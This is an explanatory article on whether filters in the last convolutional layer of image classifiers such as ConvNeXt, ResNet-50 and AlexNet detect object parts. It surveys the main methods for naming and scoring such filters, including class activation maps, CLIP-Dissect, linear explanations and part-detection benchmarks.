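# Part-specific filters in the final convolutional layer of image classifiers

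## Filters, activation maps and what part-specific means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "hen" or "barbell". Convolutional neural networks compute these scores by matching the picture against learned patterns, layer after layer. They dominated the field through the 2010s, but transformers, a design borrowed from language processing, began to overtake them after 2020. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a modernised convolutional network, ConvNeXt, could match or beat transformers of similar size.

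A filter is a pattern detector inside a convolutional network. Training on labelled pictures sets its weights, so nobody programs what it detects. In the last convolutional layer, some filters, called part-specific filters, appear to respond to one part of an object, such as an animal's head or a car's wheel, and to little else. They attract interest because they seem to make a classification easier to interpret. If one filter's output tracks heads and another's tracks wheels, a person could check which parts of the picture a class score depends on. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on what the filter responds to and how the network uses the response.

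### From a picture to a stack of maps

A colour picture is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes convolution as sliding this block across the input and computing a weighted sum at every position:

out(i, j) = b + Σ W(m, n, c) · X(i + m, j + n, c)

Here X is the input, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The sum runs over the filter's rows m and columns n and the input's channels c (a colour picture has three channels). Many networks then replace negative results with zero. The result is a grid of numbers called the filter's activation map for that picture, with high values where the local patch fits the weights and low values elsewhere.

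Each filter outputs one channel, so a layer with 96 filters has 96 channels. Filters in the next layer usually take all of these channels as input, so they respond to combinations of the patterns that the previous layer detects. Early layers respond to edges and textures, while later ones respond to more complex features. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) give a dog's head and body as examples in *ChannelExplorer*.

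ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small ConvNeXt network, takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer divides the picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and computes 96 channels, which gives a grid of 56 × 56 cells. Three later steps each halve the sides of the grid and double the number of channels, giving 28 × 28 with 192 channels, 14 × 14 with 384, and finally 7 × 7 with 768. The network thus turns the picture's 150,528 numbers into 768 activation maps of 49 cells each, or 37,632 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. ResNet-50, an older network, ends in the same 7 × 7 grid but with 2,048 channels.

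The values in one channel of this stack form an activation map, which shows where in the picture a given pattern occurs. The values in one cell, taken across all channels, form a list of 768 numbers that describes what the network has computed about one place. Research on individual filters mostly uses activation maps, but Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 49 such lists from every aircraft photograph.

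In ConvNeXt, the "filter" for a channel of the final grid is shorthand for the long chain of computation that produces the channel. Within each building block, one operation filters every channel separately with a 7 × 7 window. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) points out that this is the only step in the block that combines values from different positions. Two further operations then mix the channels at each cell, and the block adds the result to its own input. Unlike ResNet-50, ConvNeXt has no last step that sets negative values to zero, so its final activations can be negative.

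### From maps to class scores

The classifier still has to turn 768 maps into one score per class. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed doing this with global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its mean. Their network had one final map per class, so the mean of the "hen" map directly measured the evidence for a hen. Later networks dropped this one-to-one match. ConvNeXt-Tiny has 768 channels for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and a linear layer combines the channels using one learned weight for each channel-class pair.

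Write A(k; x, y) for the activation of channel k at cell (x, y), F(k) for the mean of that map, and w(k, c) for the weight of channel k in class c. The score of class c is then

S(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) · F(k)

where b(c) is a constant for the class. Since a mean is itself a sum over cells, one may first add up the channels within each cell and average afterwards. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, did so and named the result the class activation map:

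M(c; x, y) = Σₖ w(k, c) · A(k; x, y)

The mean of M over all cells, plus the constant, is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues sum over the cells instead of averaging and set the constant to zero, which makes no difference to the argument.)

In an example with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, map A is (4, 0, 0, 0), a strong response in one corner, and map B is (1, 1, 1, 1), a weak response everywhere. Both have mean 1, so average pooling gives the same value for the localised response and the diffuse one. If the class weights are 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the constant is zero, the score is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The class activation map is (8.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the first cell receives 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 and each of the others receives 0.5 × 1. Its mean is again 2.5. If map A were (1, 1, 1, 1) instead, the score would be the same but the class activation map would be flat.

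Ordinary training depends on the maps only through the scores, so it does not directly reward a filter for keeping to one part. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling even favours responses to all the regions that help identify an object, because every low cell lowers the mean, whereas maximum pooling requires only the best region. Their comparison modestly supports this. GoogLeNet's first guess failed to name and box the object correctly in 56.4% of cases with average pooling and 57.8% with maximum pooling, while the classification errors were about equal (35.0% and 35.6%).

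Class activation maps can localise objects rather well. Zhou and colleagues' best network, trained without bounding boxes, had a localisation error of 37.1% when allowed five guesses, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes. For the classes "hen" and "briard" (a breed of dog), the maps were brightest on the animal's head. This is not yet evidence of a head filter, because a class activation map adds up all channels. The brightness may come from one filter with a large weight or from hundreds that each contribute a little, so studying a single filter requires looking at its own map.

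ConvNeXt normalises the 768 means between pooling and the linear layer, i.e. it subtracts their average and divides by their spread. The effective weights therefore change in scale from one picture to the next, and the plain formula for S(c) is exact only for networks without this step, such as ResNet-50. Grad-CAM, a common generalisation, does not use fixed weights. As *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) describes the method, it weights each channel by the average rate at which the class score changes with the channel's cells, then sets negative totals to zero. Where pooling leads straight into a linear layer, that rate is w(k, c) divided by the number of cells, so Grad-CAM gives a rescaled class activation map with the negative values set to zero.

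A prototype is a learned vector or channel that represents a recurring image part. Users see it through example patches. Prototype-based methods use the final convolutional layer because its cells still correspond to positions in the image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes one such method, ProtoPNet, as comparing each prototype with every cell of a 7 × 7 grid. ProtoPNet can therefore locate the match in the image.

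### How much of the picture one cell depends on

It is tempting to treat a cell as a report on the 32 × 32 pixels beneath it. In fact each layer gathers values from a neighbourhood in the layer before, and these neighbourhoods compound. The region of the input picture that can affect a cell is its receptive field. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels as

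r = 1 + Σₗ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · s(2) ⋯ s(l − 1)

where k(l) is the width of the filters in layer l and s(l) is the stride, the number of positions by which the filter moves at each step. Strides multiply, which is why the field grows so quickly once a network starts to shrink its grid. The width is 195 pixels for AlexNet and 483 for ResNet-50. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, taking the longest path through its blocks, the formula gives 1,688 pixels, more than seven times the width of the picture. Even a corner cell can in principle depend on every pixel.

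The pixels in a receptive field do not all influence the output equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the paths from each pixel to the output. In a one-dimensional network with four layers, filters two pixels wide and all weights equal to one, five input pixels reach the output, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively, so the middle pixel has six times the influence of the outermost. As layers are added, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a network for labelling street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with noticeable influence was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150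 after.

A cell in a deep network therefore depends mostly on the area of the image around it, but most of the image can affect it. A high activation over a horse's head may be partly due to the neck or the grass.

### A part, a shape or a place

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, use "semantic part" to mean a region of an object that people can interpret, such as a wheel or a leg. They treat a filter as a part detector, which should fire on most instances of the part and rarely on anything else. A part-specific filter must do both. Many filters do neither. Some respond to a colour, a fragment of a part or several parts together, and others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

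Even a filter whose strongest responses all fall on one part may be tracking something else. Sharma's study contains an example, although it concerns a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites the 768 numbers of a cell as a combination of a few features from a large learned set) and not a single filter. The feature responded mainly to the struts between the upper and lower wings of biplanes, and 49 of its 50 strongest patches came from one aircraft type, the DH-82. These patches alone do not show whether the feature tracks struts, upright bars in general, or a position in the frame. Position is a possible explanation because Sharma cropped every photograph to the aircraft, so the struts may well tend to lie in similar places.

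Changing the picture can distinguish between these readings. The table shows what each one, in its pure form, predicts for a filter that fires on a horse's legs.

| What the filter tracks | Picture shifted | Picture rotated by 90° | Legs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named part (leg) | The response moves with the legs | The response follows the legs to their new place | The response disappears |
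| A shape (upright bar) | The response moves with the legs | The legs lose the response; bars that now stand upright gain it | The response disappears there, but remains on posts and tree trunks |
| A place (bottom of the frame) | The response stays where it was | The response stays where it was | The response stays |

The predictions for a shift rely on convolution's translation equivariance, which means that convolving a shifted picture gives the same result as shifting the output for the original. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a shift of 32 pixels should move the final maps by one cell, while smaller shifts fall between cells and change the values somewhat. A filter may still track a place, even though the same weights apply everywhere, because equivariance fails near the borders, where padding (the zeros that networks add around the edge of a map) provides a cue to position. A filter may also combine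 a part with a place, responding to legs only at the bottom of the frame. If a shift moved the legs away from the bottom, the filter's response would weaken rather than stay in place or move with the legs.

Rotation is a less clean test because convolution provides no such guarantee for it. A network that has seen few horses lying on their sides may respond weakly to a rotated leg even if the filter does track legs, so a weaker response does not by itself rule out a leg filter. New responses to things that were horizontal before the rotation, such as a fence rail, would be stronger evidence that the filter tracks upright bars instead. A half-turn is also useful because it leaves an upright bar upright but turns a leg upside down.

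Removing part of an image tests whether a filter depends on what was there, but the method of removal matters. Painting a grey box over the legs adds new edges, so Sharma blurred regions instead. Blurring the cell where the strut feature was strongest lowered the feature's activation by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.03 for a random cell. Blurring the surrounding block of 3 × 3 cells lowered it by 1.22, compared with 0.23 for a random block. The feature evidently depended on the content of that area, and on much more than one cell of it, which counts against the interpretation that it responded only to position. It remains unclear whether the feature tracked struts or upright bars, because the blur erased both at once. Deciding between them would require putting another upright object where the strut had been, or checking the response to struts that lie at an angle.

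## Naming filters from the images that excite them most

The oldest way to find out what a filter responds to is to run many images through the network, keep the ones that activate the filter most, and name what they share. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) did this for two networks with the AlexNet design, one trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and the other to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

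"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" took the 60 images that activated each filter most strongly and cropped them to the region responsible. The size of that region was estimated by moving a small patch of random pixels across each image and recording how much the activation changed at each position. In the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet network, the region was about 70 pixels wide on average, compared with 195 for the full receptive field. Paid workers then named the theme shared by the 60 crops, marked the crops that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

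Zhou and colleagues define a filter's precision as the share of fitting images. About 60% of the filters in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet network, 15 responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as legs.

High precision means that a name fits the images, but another name may fit them just as well. The workers' form gave "horizontal lines" as an example of a simple element and "leg" as an example of an object part. A worker who saw 60 standing legs could have put the filter in either category with the same precision.

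The images may also share something that viewers do not look for. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet without labels and collected the nine strongest images for some filters in its last convolutional layer. For several filters, the images showed one kind of object. Two other filters seemed to respond to background blur and depth of field, which depend on the camera settings, not the object.

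A gallery can also contain images that an optimiser generates to excite a given filter, instead of photographs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed people such images for all 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object or place for only 4.3% of the filters. This is far below the 60% above, but the two figures measure different things. Viewers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a filter for upright bars would have counted as a failure.

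### Automatic descriptions

Naming thousands of filters by hand is slow. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, first asked people to describe about 20,000 filters and other units from seven networks, each from 15 images with the active regions highlighted. They then used the answers to train a system called MILAN, which writes descriptions for new filters. It looks for the description d with the highest value of

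log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of highlighted regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the filter. The second term penalises descriptions that suit almost everything. If "animals" and "dog noses" fit a gallery equally well, "dog noses" scores higher because people use it less often. The constant λ, set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty.

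CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to score how well any text fits any picture. The method scores 20,000 common English words against each image in a large set and records the mean of the filter's activation map for each image. It then uses a variant of the formula above to pick the word that best fits the 100 images with the highest means. For units in the output layer, where the correct answer is the class name, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name from 1,000 options 95% of the time.

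Describe-and-Dissect adds a check on new images. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, describe three steps:

1. The method crops the strongest images around the active regions and adds the crops to the image set.
2. One model writes a caption for each of the strongest images, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions.
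3. An image generator makes ten new pictures for each candidate. The method runs them through the network and favours the candidate whose pictures activate the filter most and resemble the original gallery.

There are no known correct labels for filters inside a network, so these studies mostly rely on human ratings. On ResNet-50, raters gave Describe-and-Dissect an average of 4.15 out of 5, CLIP-Dissect 3.67 and MILAN 3.21. In a smaller test on the network's last block, Describe-and-Dissect's third step raised its rating only from 4.02 to 4.13. In an earlier study by Oikarinen and Weng, even words picked at random scored 2.61, while CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 3.57.

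The raters judged each description against the filter's ten strongest images. A high rating therefore shows that the description fits those images, but not necessarily that it describes the filter. Comparing the output with human descriptions also has problems. Bai and colleagues found that labelling every filter "depictions" agreed better with MILAN's training descriptions than any method's output did.

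### Legs, poles and other upright structures

Legs, poles, struts and necks have similar shapes, so a filter whose top images all show standing legs could be responding to legs or to vertical bars in general. In the human descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected, all three annotators of one filter in AlexNet's second-to-last convolutional layer wrote that it showed the legs of animals. Their agreement does not settle which of the two the filter responds to, because they all saw the same 15 images.

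The other filter is in the last block of ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Its annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These things have little in common except their shape, so this filter is the better evidence for a shape filter. The descriptions suggest that it responds to elongated things, but they don't show whether those things must be upright, because snakes and chains can lie at any angle.

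Automatic methods may make the ambiguity worse by favoring object names. CLIP-Dissect labeled a filter in the first layer of ResNet-152 "zebra", but according to Oikarinen and Weng, the filter probably just detects stripes. A filter for upright bars could similarly be labeled "leg" or "flamingo".

Three tests could separate the two readings. They are only designs: no published study appears to have run them on filters of this kind.

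- **Rotating the images by 90 degrees.** This is the rotation test described earlier, in which a weaker response to the legs is hard to interpret on its own. Comparing the drop with that of other filters in the same layer would help, because an unusual orientation should weaken their responses as well.
- **Drawing bars.** The researcher draws a plain bar about the size of the legs in the gallery and turns it in small steps from horizontal to vertical. A strong response that peaks at the vertical would be good evidence for a bar filter, because the drawing contains no leg. A weak response would be harder to interpret. The network has probably seen few such drawings in training, and the filter may need some texture or context before it responds.
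- **Showing other upright objects.** Photographs of lamp posts, tree trunks and bottles avoid this problem. The set should also include legs that are not upright, such as those of sleeping dogs. A leg filter would respond to the sleeping dogs' legs and ignore the lamp posts, and a bar filter would do the reverse. A filter that requires upright legs would respond to neither. The backgrounds should match, because legs usually come with a body and some grass, and a cell in the final layer can depend on both.

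The third step of Describe-and-Dissect comes closest to such a test, because it tests candidate names on new pictures. But it could separate legs from bars only if the language model produced both names, and even then most of the animals in the generated pictures would probably be standing.

There also appears to be no published count of filters for upright structures in a modern classifier, so it is unclear how common they are.

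### Below the strongest activations

A name that fits the images that activate a filter most strongly may not fit images further down the ranking. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1% of a filter's activations, CLIP-Dissect's names mostly fitted. In the top 1% and 5%, the images often showed quite different things. Names for colours continued to fit better than names for objects, partly because any image set has a limited number of pictures of one object.

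Whether this matters depends on how much the lower activations affect the classifier. To measure this, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set filters of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error that also takes confidence into account) changed for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then ranked the images by the filter's activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the top-ranked images. The table gives the averages for the last block.

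| Images included | Share of the filter's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (the number MILAN uses) | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (the number CLIP-Dissect uses) | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 15 contributes about ten times as much to a filter's effect as the average image. But 15 images are so few that almost all of the effect comes from images that a gallery of the top 15 leaves out.

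Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a filter by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its mean activation on any image x:

s(x) = Σᵢ w(i) · P(c(i) | x)

P(c(i) | x) is the probability that concept c(i) is present in image x. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression over the whole range of activations first finds concepts that help predict the filter's activation. The method then adds these concepts to the description one at a time, up to ten, and stops when the next one no longer noticeably improves the predictions. For the last block of ResNet-50, the descriptions average between four and five concepts.

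Two filters from this block show what the longer descriptions add. Filter 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and its description begins with snowmobile (weight 2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). At lower activations, many of the images show dogs and similar animals. The older methods miss these images, as would a gallery of the filter's strongest images. Filter 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varies with the level, so a gallery of its strongest images would suggest too narrow a name.

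To test the descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng used a second SigLIP model to estimate which concepts were present in 10,000 images not used in the fitting, then correlated the predicted activations with the real ones. MILAN's descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.09, CLIP-Dissect's 0.19, and the linear explanations 0.29 with labels and 0.38 with SigLIP. Part of SigLIP's advantage came from using related models to produce the explanations and to test them. When a CLIP model estimated the concepts in the test instead, SigLIP's score fell to 0.30, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

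Even the best of these descriptions has a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the filter's activations. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the filter's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. The linear explanations with SigLIP scored 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the filter's average activation and 1 is perfect.

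Linear explanations would not easily separate legs from bars either. They consider whether a concept is present in the image but not its location, and a photograph of a standing horse contains both legs and upright shapes.

### Splitting a channel that mixes two concepts

One can change the network so that each concept in a polysemantic filter has its own channel, instead of writing a longer description of the filter. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) did this for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

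The first step is to find channels that are relevant to two classes. A channel's estimated contribution to a class score is its activations multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with them. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total contribution in at least 75% of the class's training images. The 3% threshold is high, since an equal share among 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%.

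A channel can pass this test for two classes because the classes share a feature, as two breeds of dog do. Hesse and colleagues therefore check which channels of the previous layer contribute to its activation. For each class, they list the average contribution of every earlier channel. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. They treat the channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, a threshold they chose because nearly all the class pairs below it were unrelated in meaning.

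To split the channel, they sort its inputs into three groups. Let A be the total input from earlier channels that matter mainly for the first class, B the total from those that matter mainly for the second, and R the rest. The original channel computes A + B + R. Three new channels compute A + R, B + R and R, and the network adds the first two and subtracts the third:

(A + R) + (B + R) − R = A + B + R

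The later layers thus receive the same values as before, and the classifier's predictions do not change.

Channel 1660, for example, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists have a similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel responded to clocks about as strongly as the original had and barely to cauliflowers, while the other responded to cauliflowers and barely to clocks. Across all the channels that met the criterion, the new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class, and −9% and −21% on the other class. The third channel stayed close to zero.

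The method depends on thresholds that Hesse and colleagues set by hand, and it only finds mixtures that fall into different classes. Its comparison of inputs might still help with upright structures. If flamingos and flagpoles activated a filter through the same earlier channels, it would more likely be responding to a shared shape, whereas different channels would probably mean it was responding to two separate things.

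### Images that a gallery leaves out

A gallery can show that a certain kind of image excites a filter strongly, but not how often the filter does not respond to similar images or responds to something else. Gale and colleagues give an example from AlexNet, although the unit belongs to the layer just after the last convolutional one. Of its 60 strongest images, 98% show monarch butterflies, so by the usual standard it is a butterfly detector. Yet 72 other monarch images did not activate it at all. Of the images above the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% showed something other than a monarch.

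This last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the images. Even if a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly accepted only 10% of the other images, more than 98% of the images it accepted would not show monarchs. The unit does respond to something that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, but "butterfly detector" overstates how selective it is. Similarly, testing whether a supposed leg filter responds to most legs and little else requires images in which the legs are already marked, chosen regardless of whether they excite the filter.

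## Scoring filters against annotated parts and human judgement

Some datasets include the location of each object's parts. In the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, for example, people marked 15 parts, such as the beak and the left wing, in 11,788 photographs. These labels let researchers check a filter on every beak in a dataset, including those that barely activate it.

### Choosing one channel for each bird part

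Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the bird labels to look for part detectors in a network with the AlexNet design, which had learned to classify ImageNet and had 256 channels after its last convolutional layer. For each channel and photograph, they computed how strongly each pixel affected the channel's total output, and took the centre of the main cluster of influential pixels as the channel's location. For each part, they then chose the channel k with the smallest value of

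Σᵢ ‖μ(i, k) − z(i)‖²

Here μ(i, k) is the location of channel k in training photograph i, and z(i) is the annotated position of the part.

On new photographs, the chosen channels missed their parts by an average of 16% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. An earlier method, which copied part positions from similar training photographs, missed by 18%. For a bird in a box of 300 × 400 pixels, 16% is 80 pixels, which is close enough to tell a head from a tail but not an eye from a beak. The choice of channels was similarly coarse, with five channels covering all 15 parts. Channel 208 came closest for the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat, breast and both eyes. A second channel came closest for the belly and both legs, and a third for both wings. The back and tail each had a channel of their own.

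This procedure always finds a channel, because one of the 256 has to be the nearest. It also uses only photographs of birds, so it cannot show whether a channel responds to other things. *Neural Activation Constellations* (Simon and Rodner, 2015) includes an example of a channel that responds to the heads of both birds and dogs.

Simon and Rodner's own method needs no part labels. It relies on the idea that channels responding to parts of the same object should keep roughly the same positions relative to each other, whereas a channel responding to leaves in the background should not. For each view of an object, such as the front or the side, the method selects the channels with the smallest values of

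Σᵢ ‖μ(i, k) − a(i) − d(k)‖²

where a(i) is a reference point on the object in photograph i and d(k) is the channel's usual offset from that point. A classifier then receives close-up crops around the selected locations along with the whole photograph.

With AlexNet, adding crops around the selected channels raised bird classification accuracy from 52.2% to 68.5%, but crops around randomly chosen channels raised it to 60.3%. With VGG-19, a deeper network, accuracy was 71.9% without crops, 79.4% with crops around random channels and 81.0% with crops around selected ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from having close-ups at all, and the improvement is only weak evidence that the selected channels detect parts. Simon and Rodner list the assumption that one channel corresponds to one part as a limitation.

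### Turning a filter into a part detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set a harder test, in which a filter loses points for firing on anything other than the part. Their study appeared in 2016, and the figures here come from the extended 2018 journal version. They took their labels from PASCAL-Part, a dataset that outlines the parts of objects in photographs. After merging some labels and dropping tiny or rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. A horse's leg and a cow's leg counted as separate parts. The main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to detect 20 kinds of object.

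An activation map contains no boxes, so the researchers had to construct them:

1. Every local peak in a filter's activation map becomes a detection, however low the peak. Its score is the activation at the peak.
2. A regressor, i.e. a formula fitted to examples, turns the peak into a box. The receptive field is a large square that usually covers most of the object, while a leg is small and narrow. The regressor predicts the centre, width and height of the part from 11 numbers: the two coordinates of the peak and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 block around it. Each pair of filter and part has its own regressor.
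3. After removing duplicates, the researchers compare the boxes with the annotated ones. A detection is correct if its intersection over union with an annotated box (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) is at least 0.4.

The third step allows moderate errors. For example, two boxes of equal height might each be 100 pixels wide, with one shifted 40 pixels to the right of the other. They share 60 pixels of width and together cover 140, so the overlap is 0.43 and the detection counts. With a shift of 50 pixels, the overlap is 0.33 and the detection fails.

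The final score is the average precision. To calculate it, one ranks all of a filter's detections by activation and notes, at each correct one, what share of the detections so far are correct. One then averages these shares over all annotated instances of the part, counting each missed instance as zero. Suppose there are three annotated legs, and the filter's first and third detections are correct, its second is wrong, and it misses the remaining leg. The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.56, or 56 on the study's scale of 0 to 100. A filter scores highly only if it finds most legs and ranks few other things above them.

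The test conditions favoured the filters. The network saw each object cropped to its bounding box, the test for cow heads used only pictures of cows, and the network had trained on the test pictures. The regressor also helped, raising the best filters' average from 6.1 to 19.0.

### Combining filters

One filter may respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also scored combinations of filters, pooling their detections. A layer of 256 filters has too many combinations to test them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each candidate is a list of 256 zeros and ones that specifies which filters to include. The search starts with 200 candidates of about five filters each. In each of 100 rounds, it favours the candidates with the highest average precision, mixes their lists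 and flips some entries at random.

The resulting combinations had about 19 filters on average and raised the mean score from 19.0 to 24.2. Taking the same number of filters with the best individual scores gave 18.8, because these filters often detected the same instances and added false detections. Using all 256 filters gave 9.2.

The table shows the scores for some of the parts. The first column is for the first layer of the network, and the other two are for the last convolutional layer.

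| Part | Best first-layer filter | Best last-layer filter | Best last-layer combination (number of filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 (29) |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 (10) |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 (1) |
| Cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 (34) |
| Horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 (14) |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 (10) |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 (6) |
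| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 (18.8) |

The first column serves as a baseline, because first-layer filters respond to simple features such as edges and colours. One of them still scores 48.7 on horse torsos, presumably because a torso fills so much of a cropped horse that the regressor can predict its box from very little information. The last layer's high score on torsos is therefore weak evidence for a torso filter. The evidence for a filter specific to people's heads is much stronger, because the score rises from 6.6 to 58.2 and the search found no combination of filters better than a single one.

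### Which parts emerged

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if the best combination of filters in the last convolutional layer scored above 30. Of the 105 parts, 34 emerged. Horse legs were among them only because 14 filters together scored 33.0, as no single filter scored above 30 for that part.

They also tried a looser standard, which required a combination to find at least half of a part's instances, however often it fired elsewhere. This raised the count to 71. For many parts, then, some filters respond to most instances but also to many other things, so they meet only one of the two requirements for a part detector.

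Large parts tended to score higher than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's score and its size relative to the object. The overlap rule may explain some of this, because a 40-pixel error leaves an overlap of 0.43 between boxes 100 pixels wide but only 0.11 between boxes 50 pixels wide. Size does not fully explain the scores, since people's heads and the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes scored around 60 despite covering only about a fifth of the object.

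An AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet pictures did nearly as well as the main network, whose training in object detection might have encouraged part filters. The classifier's combinations averaged 23.2. Those of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes averaged 18.1, which fits the idea that networks learn parts to the extent that parts help with their task. Greater depth made no clear difference. VGG-16, a network with 16 layers, averaged 22.1 after training for classification and 26.1 after further training for detection.

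### What people saw in the same filters

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as car door handles, so a filter that scored badly might have been responding to an unlabeled part. To check this, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had two expert annotators look at the filters in the last convolutional layer. For each filter and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten images of that class with the strongest activations, with the active areas highlighted. The annotator then judged whether the highlights covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten and, if so, named it. This made 4,096 questions. On the classes that both annotators judged, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

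For each kind of object, an average of 7% of the filters (about 18) responded to a semantic part, 3% to background, such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. About 78% responded to nothing the annotators could name. Among the few filters whose removal lowered an object's score the most, 40% responded to a semantic part.

A difference in how images were chosen may explain the apparent conflict between the figure of 78% and the gallery study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in which about 60% of filters had a clear theme. That study took each filter's strongest images from the whole dataset, while this one took ten for every kind of object. A filter for dogs' heads need not respond consistently to trains, so its ten strongest train pictures may have nothing in common. It would then count as a part filter for dogs and as unnameable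 for trains. The 7% is also an average over kinds of object, so the share of filters that respond to a part of at least one kind could be considerably higher.

Some filters responded to the same part in several kinds of object, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. Another responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it responded to several things at once, possibly because of a more complex pattern that people do not notice. A simpler possibility is that the filter may have responded to contact with the ground or to the lower part of the frame. Wheels, legs and paws all tend to be at the bottom of an object, where it meets the ground, and the pictures were cropped to the object. Shifting the object within the picture would help to decide between these explanations, but the study did not include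 such a test.

### Why people found 59 parts and the scores only 34

According to the annotators, 59 of the 105 labelled parts had at least one filter. They also named nearly 30 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, such as the spokes of a bicycle and the neck of a bottle.

The annotators' standard was stricter than the detection score in requiring a single filter to be enough, whereas the score allowed combinations, but it was otherwise much easier to meet. The annotators saw only the ten strongest pictures of each object, so they might not notice if a filter missed most legs or fired on many other things. They also accepted a highlight that roughly covered the right area, while the score required an overlap of 0.4 with the annotated box.

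The two lists otherwise overlap quite well. The annotators also found 24 of the 34 parts that emerged by the detection score. Four of the ten they did not find were animals' torsos, for which they preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back". Four more were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are views more than parts. The last two were the stern of an aeroplane and the body of a bottle.

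### Network Dissection

A year after the first version of that study, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published *Network Dissection*, a method that needs neither boxes nor a regressor. They combined several datasets into one with 1,197 labelled concepts, including colours, textures, objects, scenes and parts. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

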